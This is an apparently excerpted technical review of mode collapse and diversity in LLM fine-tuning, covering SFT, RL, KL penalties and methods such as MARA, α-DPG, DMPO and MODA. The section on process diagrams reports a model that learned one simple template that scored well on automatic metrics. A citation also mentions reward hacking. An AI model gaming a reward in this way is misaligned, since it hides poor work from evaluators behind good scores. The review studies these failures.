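A model can also be more varied than the people it imitates. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures this with the collision ratio, the model's collision probability divided by the target population's. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

The experimenters ran SFT on four released chat models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using answers to three large opinion surveys in which many people answered each question. Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1, but training on small amounts of data made it worse, and its ratio reached 2.2 on one survey. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

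They repeated the test on programming problems with many human solutions, and counted two programs as similar if few edits would turn one's structure into the other's. Before SFT, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than the human programmers did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. SFT moved all four models towards the human level of variety.

Limited training data can make a model less varied than people or more varied. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and small training samples produce a 70/30 model half the time and a 30/70 model otherwise. The models are right on average, but each has a collision probability (the chance that two sampled answers match) of 0.58 instead of 0.50, so each varies too little. Now suppose people split 90/10, but the model has only learned a 70/30 split. Its collision probability is 0.58, compared with 0.82 for people, so it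 varies too much.

More data fixes both problems because the gap has a limit:

|collision probability of model − that of target| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

This is the forward KL that SFT minimises. At 0.01 nats, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

The study did not include a model trained with RL. If the reward were the chance of matching a randomly chosen respondent, and there were no penalty, the best policy would always give the most common answer.

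### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What SFT learned from | Measure of variety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | One summary per post, used once | Wording and meaning | SFT far more varied than RL |
| Karouzos and colleagues (Think) | Answers from two models | Meaning | SFT removed most of the base model's variety |
| Khan and colleagues | One solution per problem, nearly memorised | Final answers | SFT narrower than RL |
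| *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* | Many people's answers per question | Chance of a match, or similar structure | SFT close to human variety |

Having a single reference per prompt doesn't by itself make an SFT model's output narrow. Kirk and colleagues had only one summary per post, and their SFT model's output was still varied. The model went through the data only once, so it had little chance to memorise any summary, and it could learn from thousands of posts that people summarise in many ways. Data from one or two teacher models offer less of this variety, and repeated training on one solution per problem makes the model less likely to produce other solutions. When each question has many human answers, the SFT target is varied too.

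The measured loss of variety depends on the task and the baseline. Summaries and stories have many good versions, while a mathematics problem has one correct answer and a range of mistakes. An SFT model can be less varied than the base model but much more varied than the RL model trained from it, so the 2023 and 2026 results can both be correct.

### A template that scored well

A 2026 experiment shows how RL can reduce a model to a single pattern while its scores still look good. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams, which the models write out as structured text. The reward was the average of three automatic scores:

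- The syntactic score checks 16 rules of the diagram language, such as whether every branch that splits also rejoins.
- The pragmatic score uses 15 measures of how easy a diagram is to read, most of which favour small and simple ones.
- The semantic score measures similarity to a reference diagram.

The RL algorithm was related to GRPO but used the probability of the whole text. Invalid diagrams received a reward of −1 in one setting and 0 in another. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 14B on 105 new descriptions. The three scores cover valid diagrams only, and the last two columns give the average reward over all 105 descriptions under each rule for invalid diagrams.

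| Model | Valid | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | Reward if invalid = 0 | Reward if invalid = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78 | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| SFT, then RL with −1 | 101 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| SFT, then RL with 0 | 104 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The model in the last row produced the most valid diagrams and had the best pragmatic score, and its average reward was far above the SFT model's. But its syntactic scores had a standard deviation of only 0.002 across the descriptions, and almost every diagram followed 12 of the 16 rules. Rombach and colleagues conclude that it had learned to use one small, simple structure for every process, however complicated. The semantic score fell only slightly, which suggests that the model still filled in labels from each description.

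They argue that the −1 penalty prevents such a collapse, because a model that must produce valid diagrams for many different processes can't rely on one template. Their figures don't support this explanation. The template was valid more often than the penalised model's diagrams and earns a higher reward than they do under the −1 rule. Under the rule that produced it, the template earns slightly less than those diagrams. The difference between the runs may be due more to the path training took, one of the causes of collapse described earlier, or to chance. Two of the Llama runs had mathematically identical rewards but finished with syntactic scores of 0.87 and 0.93.

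Averages of quality can't reveal a template because they score each text separately:

average quality = Σ π(y) · quality(y)

If every diagram scores 0.75, the average is 0.75 whether the diagrams are all alike or all different. Measuring variety requires comparing texts with each other, and this formula only averages their individual scores. Sample perplexity has a similar limitation, as the five-output example showed.

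The spread of the scores is only indirect evidence of variety. In the Llama experiments, RL reduced the standard deviation of the pragmatic score from 0.085 to 0.013, which Rombach and colleagues welcome as greater consistency. Very different diagrams could all be equally easy to read, so this drop alone doesn't show whether the diagrams became less varied. The Qwen figure revealed the template because diagrams of unrelated processes are unlikely to all break the same number of rules.

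Head-to-head comparisons also fail to detect the loss of variety, because the judge sees only one text from each model. In the Olmo experiments, the final Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of story comparisons with the base model, although the effective number of different stories per prompt had fallen from 6.9 to about 2.6. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) cites another case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of a system's output fell 6.5-fold.

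Evaluators can tell whether a model reuses a template for its diagrams by comparing its outputs for descriptions that call for different diagrams. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly wouldn't show this, since a good model may also produce much the same diagram each time from the same description.

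## Can a model score well and keep its variety?

Several training methods keep more variety than ordinary RL, though their individual samples are usually somewhat worse. Some change the policy's target distribution, some change the divergence used to measure the policy's distance from that target, and others change the prompt or the SFT loss. Changing only the divergence can't help if the target is narrow, and making the target more varied doesn't help much unless training brings the policy close to it.

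### Raising the reward of rare good texts

Two texts are equally likely under the optimal policy when the gap in their rewards exactly offsets the gap in their log-probabilities under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues build a method on this condition, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold above which a text counts as good. In each batch, the good text with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor z, and every good text y gets the reward

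r(z) + β · log[ρ(z) / ρ(y)]

Texts below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. The two peaks described earlier had rewards of 0.75 and 1 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. If both count as good, the first is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.75. At β = 0.1, the second text's reward changes from 1 to 0.75 + 0.1 × 1.90 = 0.94. The split between the two texts depended heavily on β with ordinary rewards, but it is even at any β with MARA because the bonus is proportional to β.

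Subtracting the KL penalty from MARA's reward cancels ρ(y), which leaves

r(z) + β · log ρ(z) − β · log π(y)

The first two terms are the same for every good text, and the last term is larger for texts that the policy rarely generates. MARA therefore replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus among good texts.

This removes any reason to prefer one good text to another. In the example, the better text's reward falls from 1 to 0.94, and its original lead of 0.25 no longer counts. MARA's target also ignores differences in the probabilities the reference model assigns to passing texts, which often reflect qualities that the reward doesn't measure. A clumsy proof and a clear one may both pass a check, and MARA's target makes them equally likely. The bonus can be large for long texts. If a passing text is 40 nats less probable than the anchor, it gets an extra 4 points at β = 0.1, while the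 reward for being correct is only 1.

When the task was to produce a 1 or a 2, ordinary RL nearly always collapsed to one answer, but many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and still used the right format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model. The table shows the training reward, then results on separate test prompts, scored by a second reward model.

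| Method | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

GX-Chen and colleagues say on their project page that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. The test rewards fit the claim about quality, but the diversity results are mixed. Wording became more varied, but variety of meaning stayed below the base model's and was no higher than with GRPO. The standard error on the number of distinct answers is about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version of MARA has a convincing lead on that measure. MARA needs no extra samples, since a KL penalty already requires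 the reference probabilities.

### Dividing the reward by how common an answer is

Ordinary RL updates common answers more often than rare ones, which lets an early lead grow. To offset this, Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by its current probability, a method they call inverse probability scaling. In their idealised analysis, training then settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward:

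π(answer) = r(answer) / sum of the rewards of all answers

In practice, they estimate an answer's probability from its share of a GRPO group. Suppose a group of eight contains six copies of correct answer A and two of correct answer B. Ordinary GRPO gives every copy an advantage of zero, because every reward is 1. Dividing each reward by the answer's share raises the reward to 1/0.75 = 1.33 for each A and 1/0.25 = 4 for each B. The group's average reward is now 2 and its standard deviation is 1.155, so each A has an advantage of −0.58 and each B has 1.73, and the update shifts probability from A to B.

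The target makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward, so with a yes-or-no reward, all correct answers are equally likely and wrong ones have zero probability. With graded rewards, matching the target can lower the average reward. If one answer has a reward of 1 and ten mediocre answers have 0.2 each, a policy that matches the target writes the best answer only a third of the time.

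The method also depends on answers repeating within a group. If all eight texts in a group are different, each has an estimated probability of 1/8, so every reward is multiplied by eight. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that factor, and the method becomes ordinary GRPO. For stories or essays, developers would first have to decide which texts count as the same answer. The method doesn't protect variety within an answer either. On the grid with two equally good goals, the scaled policy kept visiting both but used only a few of the paths to each.

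The main test used the puzzles with several valid answers, where GRPO had found few of those answers. The figures are the percentage of valid answers found by repeated sampling. FlowRL is another method that trains towards a reward-weighted distribution.

| Method | Causal graphs | Three-dimensional structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
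| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These large gains depend on the settings. Very small estimated probabilities produce huge rewards and unstable updates, so the experimenters set a floor on the estimate, which weakens the correction. The 43.9% on the causal graphs is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and floor, and the others ranged from 18% to 42%. With groups of four, the method did hardly better than GRPO.

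Both this method and MARA were also tested on generating molecules, which a model can write as strings of text. The two papers used the same reward functions and the same baseline, an RL method called REINVENT, but REINVENT performed very differently in each. On one task, it found 1 molecule with a reward above 0.80 in 5,000 evaluations in Sinha and colleagues' paper. In GX-Chen and colleagues' MARA paper, it found 5,433, and reached the first 100 within about 1,430 evaluations. On the other task, inverse probability scaling found 1,580 molecules above 0.85 and its own baseline found 418, but REINVENT alone found 1,614 in the MARA paper. MARA improved on this stronger baseline by 4% to 12%.

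### Why a forward KL penalty may not be enough

In the five-output example, replacing the usual reverse KL penalty with forward KL, β · KL(ρ ‖ π), adds failures without making the good answers more evenly spread. Forward KL is supposed to cover every mode because it penalises the policy for dropping anything the reference model writes, but that includes wrong answers. With a yes-or-no reward and β at 0.1, the best policy gives the three good outputs probabilities of 0.19, 0.42 and 0.34. Those are the same proportions as under reverse KL, but the policy fails 4.8% of the time instead of 0.005%.

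GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, for rewards in general, the gradient of this objective isn't the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so training with it isn't guaranteed to cover every mode.

When rewards are graded, the penalty does make the target less extreme. *Beyond Reverse KL* used this in 2023 to build versions of DPO for other f-divergences. For forward KL, the formula for the best policy gives r(y) = Λ − β · ρ(y)/π(y). The constant Λ cancels between two texts, as Z did in ordinary DPO, and the margin in the loss becomes

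m = β · [ρ(y⁻)/π(y⁻) − ρ(y⁺)/π(y⁺)]

When judges prefer one text to another 88% of the time, ordinary DPO at β = 0.1 has to multiply the odds of the preferred text over the rejected one by about 485 million. Here, cutting the rejected text to 1/21 of its reference probability is enough, even if the preferred text's probability stays the same. The paper reported that these alternatives produced more varied replies but agreed somewhat less with human preferences.

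Evidence also suggests that a forward KL penalty helps with yes-or-no rewards. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual penalty with forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, computed on samples from the initial policy. They report higher pass@1 and pass@k and less forgetting on mathematics and database queries.

This result can fit the theory because, in training, the two penalties give very different updates to answers the policy rarely writes. In the earlier example, the reference model writes an answer 40% of the time and the policy writes it 0.1% of the time. The reverse KL penalty gave an update of only about 0.00006 at β = 0.01, because the policy hardly ever samples the answer. The forward KL penalty uses samples from the reference model, and its update to the answer's logit is β · (0.4 − 0.001), or about 0.004, which is over 60 times larger.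 Forward KL can therefore help recover answers that training has nearly lost, even when it doesn't make the target more varied.

*SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to remove, replace or gradually reduce the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. It concludes that these changes can raise pass@k but often make training unstable, with reward hacking or lower pass@1.

### From forward to reverse KL in one setting

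Distributional policy gradients fit the policy to a target distribution chosen in advance, without adding a penalty to a reward. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman applied the approach to controlled text generation in 2020. Their target was the distribution closest to the base model that satisfies a given constraint. For a yes-or-no constraint, this is the filtered model, written p.

Sampling from p directly means discarding every failed attempt by the base model. In its simplest form, the method samples from the current policy instead and corrects for the difference by giving each text the weight

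p(y) / π(y) − 1

On average, this is the gradient that reduces the forward KL from p to the policy. The 2020 version sampled from a saved copy of the policy and updated that copy only when training seemed to have brought the policy closer to the target. SFT on filtered base-model samples has the same target and divergence, but it reuses a fixed set of texts and can overfit to them. The policy's samples are always new, and more of them pass the filter as training goes on. In 2023, Go and colleagues extended the method to any f-divergence.

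Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use that extension to move between the two directions of KL with one number, α. Their method, α-DPG, gives each text the training signal

min{ [p(y) / π(y)]^(1−α) − 1, 10 }

and subtracts the average signal of the other texts for the same prompt. An α of 0 gives forward KL, and as α approaches 1 the method approaches reverse KL. The table applies the formula to four kinds of text.

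| Text | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, written 100 times too rarely | 10 (capped from 99) | 9 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Passes, written as often as in the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes, written 4 times too often | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.13 | −0.001 |
| Fails | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, all passing texts get nearly the same signal and failing texts get one a full point lower, so training is almost the same as ordinary RL with a pass-or-fail reward. At low α, a passing text that the model rarely produces counts for far more than one it produces often.

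Kruszewski and colleagues also prove an identity that separates success from variety. If s is the policy's success rate and π₊ is the policy restricted to its passing texts, the α-divergence from the target is

(1 − s^α) / [α(1 − α)] + s^α · D(π₊, p)

The first term depends only on how often the policy fails, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. The second measures how much the policy distorts the proportions among good texts. In their example, two outputs are good and one is bad. An even policy writes all three about equally often, and a lopsided policy writes one good output 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. At α = 0.1, the even policy is closer to the target, with a divergence of 0.45 against 0.56. At α = 0.5, the lopsided policy is closer, with 0.58 against 0.75, because it fails less often.

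### Theorem proving with α-DPG

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, on about 10,000 problems and generated 256 proofs for each of 200 held-out problems. The last column of the table shows the entropy of the previously proved results used in the proofs. Pass@k training rewards a group of attempts if at least one succeeds, and the rank bonus favours correct proofs to which the policy assigns low probability.

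| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of results used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 | 4.27 |
| GRPO with rank bonus | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 3.86 |
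| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 | 2.69 |

GRPO gained almost 15 points at pass@1 but solved fewer problems than its starting model when both had 256 attempts. The starting model caught up at about 16 attempts. α-DPG with α = 0.25 solved 15 more of the 200 problems than GRPO but scored 8 points lower at pass@1. The evidence that α-DPG has the best coverage of any method is weaker, because it solved only two more problems than pass@k training.

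Changing α mostly improves one measure while worsening the other. At 0.9, the results are about the same as for GRPO with the rank bonus. The clearest improvement is at 0.997, where the model scored 2.2 points higher than GRPO at pass@1 and solved five more problems at pass@256.

For one test problem, the model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof 16 times. That proof's perplexity under the starting model was close to those of the other models' proofs, so perplexity did not reveal the loss of variety.

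α-DPG uses no more samples than GRPO. It has to estimate the starting model's pass rate on each problem to calculate p, but four samples from the policy worked about as well as 128 from the starting model. The main cost is variance. When α is 0.5 or lower, training is unstable unless the signal has a cap, and the cap limits the correction for exactly those good texts that the policy neglects most. The evidence also covers only one task and one base model.

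Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL rather than to the target. Their results fit that view but don't prove it, because changing the divergence changes both the best policy the network can represent and the path training takes. They suggest raising α gradually during training. If the model then kept more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the training path would be at least partly responsible for the loss.

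### Matching rewards within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which adds a distribution-matching term to GRPO. For each group of sampled answers, DMPO turns the rewards into target shares proportional to exp(reward/temperature), and turns the policy's average log-probability per token into shares in the same way. The added loss is the squared difference between the two sets of shares.

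The paper presents this term as an approximation to forward KL, chosen because true forward KL can produce enormous gradients. But squared error treats the two distributions symmetrically, so it has no particular tendency to cover modes, and the term does not protect answers missing from the group. Averaging over tokens also hides large differences in probability between whole answers. Suppose two equally good 200-token answers have average log-probabilities of −0.3 and −0.5 per token. Their shares are 55% and 45%, close to the 50% target, although the first answer is e⁴⁰ times as probable as the second.

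The main tests were optimisation puzzles, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. The quality ratio compares the model's solution with a standard solver's, and an invalid solution scores zero.

| Benchmark | GRPO: valid | DMPO: valid | GRPO: quality ratio | DMPO: quality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles in text | 83.4 | 85.3 | 40.1 | 43.9 |
| Puzzles with images | 55.7 | 61.9 | 38.4 | 43.1 |

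Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 42.5% to 44.5%. These results show better solutions but don't measure variety. Li and colleagues treat a low score on the quality ratio as a symptom of mode collapse, although a model could also score low because it searches badly in many different ways. Their training curves show lower entropy for DMPO than for GRPO, which they interpret as "structured diversity". The test doesn't compare several solutions to the same puzzle, so it can't show that DMPO keeps more of them.

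An ablation comparing squared error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence is also hard to interpret, because the two may have been tested on different puzzles. Squared error has a much higher quality ratio, 43.9 versus 38.6. But the 43.9 matches DMPO's result on the text puzzles, while the GRPO row beside it comes from the puzzles with images.

### Asking for a different answer each time

A user needs variety when asking for ten ideas, but not when asking for one reliable answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model for both uses with mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MODA). During training, the system prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles without describing them. The model answers each prompt once in every role, and GRPO compares the six answers. Leaving the role out is meant to give the model's standard behaviour.

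The reward adds a quality score to a diversity score and subtracts penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting. An answer's diversity score is

(1 − cosine similarity to the nearest of the other five answers) / 2

A near-copy with a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.05, and an answer with a similarity of 0.2 earns 0.4. Measuring similarity to the nearest answer prevents one outlier from raising the score of five similar ones. An answer earns diversity credit only if its quality passes a threshold, which is calculated for each prompt from five of the original model's answers. This stops the policy from earning credit for answers that differ only because they are bad.

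Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with MODA and compared it with models trained using Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which applies DPO to answers that are both good and unusual. MODA scored 0.482 for diversity of meaning, against 0.274 for the strongest DivPO model, and its effective number of different answers was 4.4, against 2.86. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original model gave 18 different shades and MODA gave 40. On seven tests of general ability, MODA's average pass@1 was 10.3 points above the original model's and 7.0 above DivPO's. The quality reward may account for that gain, so the result doesn't show that variety improves ability.

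MODA's variety comes mainly from changing the prompt. If each role always gave one fixed answer, and the six answers were far apart, MODA would earn full diversity credit. Its entropy across roles would be at most log 6, or 1.8 nats, and its entropy within a role would be zero. As with ordinary sampling, getting varied answers also requires generating several. The measure of meaning and the training reward both use sentence embeddings, which favours MODA in that comparison.

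### Keeping variety during SFT

If SFT has already narrowed a model, RL starts with fewer kinds of answer to reinforce. SED-SFT, the method whose less repetitive solutions came up earlier, tries to prevent this. Chen and colleagues add a term to the usual loss that depends on the probability q the model gives to the reference text's next token:

−log q + (q − 1/2)²

They apply the extra term only where several next tokens are plausible. In their best setting, these are the 30% of positions where the two most likely tokens have the lowest combined probability. At other positions, such as the middle of a fixed phrase, encouraging alternatives would mostly add errors.

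The term is meant to push q towards 0.5, but if the data contain only one continuation, the combined loss is still lowest at q = 1. The term multiplies ordinary SFT's push on the correct token's logit by (1 − q)(1 + 2q), which is 1 at q = 0.5, 0.28 at 0.9 and 0.03 at 0.99. SED-SFT therefore slows the model's approach to certainty, but long enough training on one solution per problem could still reduce the variety of its outputs.

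The researchers ran SFT with four losses, then ran the same RL on each resulting model. GEM encourages variety at every position, and DFT weights each token by the model's confidence in it. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. Self-BLEU was measured on the Llama model after SFT, and lower scores mean more varied wording.

| SFT loss | Self-BLEU | Llama 3B: after SFT | After RL | Qwen 7B: after SFT | After RL |
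|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.1 | 22.3 | 35.7 | 43.3 | 56.0 |
| GEM | 38.5 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 40.9 | 55.5 |
| DFT | 51.3 | 25.4 | 31.0 | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| SED-SFT | 35.6 | 22.0 | 37.7 | 42.3 | 57.2 |

SED-SFT lowered accuracy by up to one point after SFT but raised it by one to two points after RL. DFT was the most accurate and most repetitive of the four methods after SFT, and the least accurate after RL. Variety alone doesn't explain the ranking, because GEM was more varied than ordinary SFT and still did worse after RL.

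The gain also depends on the settings. Two of the six settings tried on Llama beat ordinary SFT by more than a point, two matched it and two did worse. The Self-BLEU scores are for the models before RL, so the test shows that variety can help RL find correct answers, but not that the final model keeps that variety.

### A new frontier, or another point on the old one?

No method can exceed the reward-KL frontier, and some of these remedies are designed to produce policies below it. In the five-output example, MARA and inverse probability scaling are both designed to give each of the three good outputs a probability of one third. That policy is 0.75 nats from the base model and has an entropy of 1.10 nats. The filtered model succeeds just as often at a distance of 0.69 nats, but its entropy is 1.05 nats. Both differences are small because the base model already spread probability fairly evenly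 across the good outputs. They would be much larger if one good output dominated.

α-DPG aims at the filtered model itself, which is on the frontier. Its possible advantage is in getting closer to that target than ordinary RL does, so it could improve both single-sample quality and variety. The result at α = 0.997 suggests a modest improvement of this kind. At low α, it gives up success on the first attempt for success over many, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many attempts the user can check.

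A simple control would help separate real improvements from such trades between score and variety. If a user of the Lean models took half the proofs from the starting model and half from GRPO, pass@1 would be 62.7%, almost exactly that of α-DPG at 0.5, without a new training method. With 256 attempts, the pair would solve on average at least as many problems as the starting model does with 128. A method that keeps variety has to beat both mixtures like this one and ordinary RL models sampled at a higher temperature to show that it improves on the trade-off already available.
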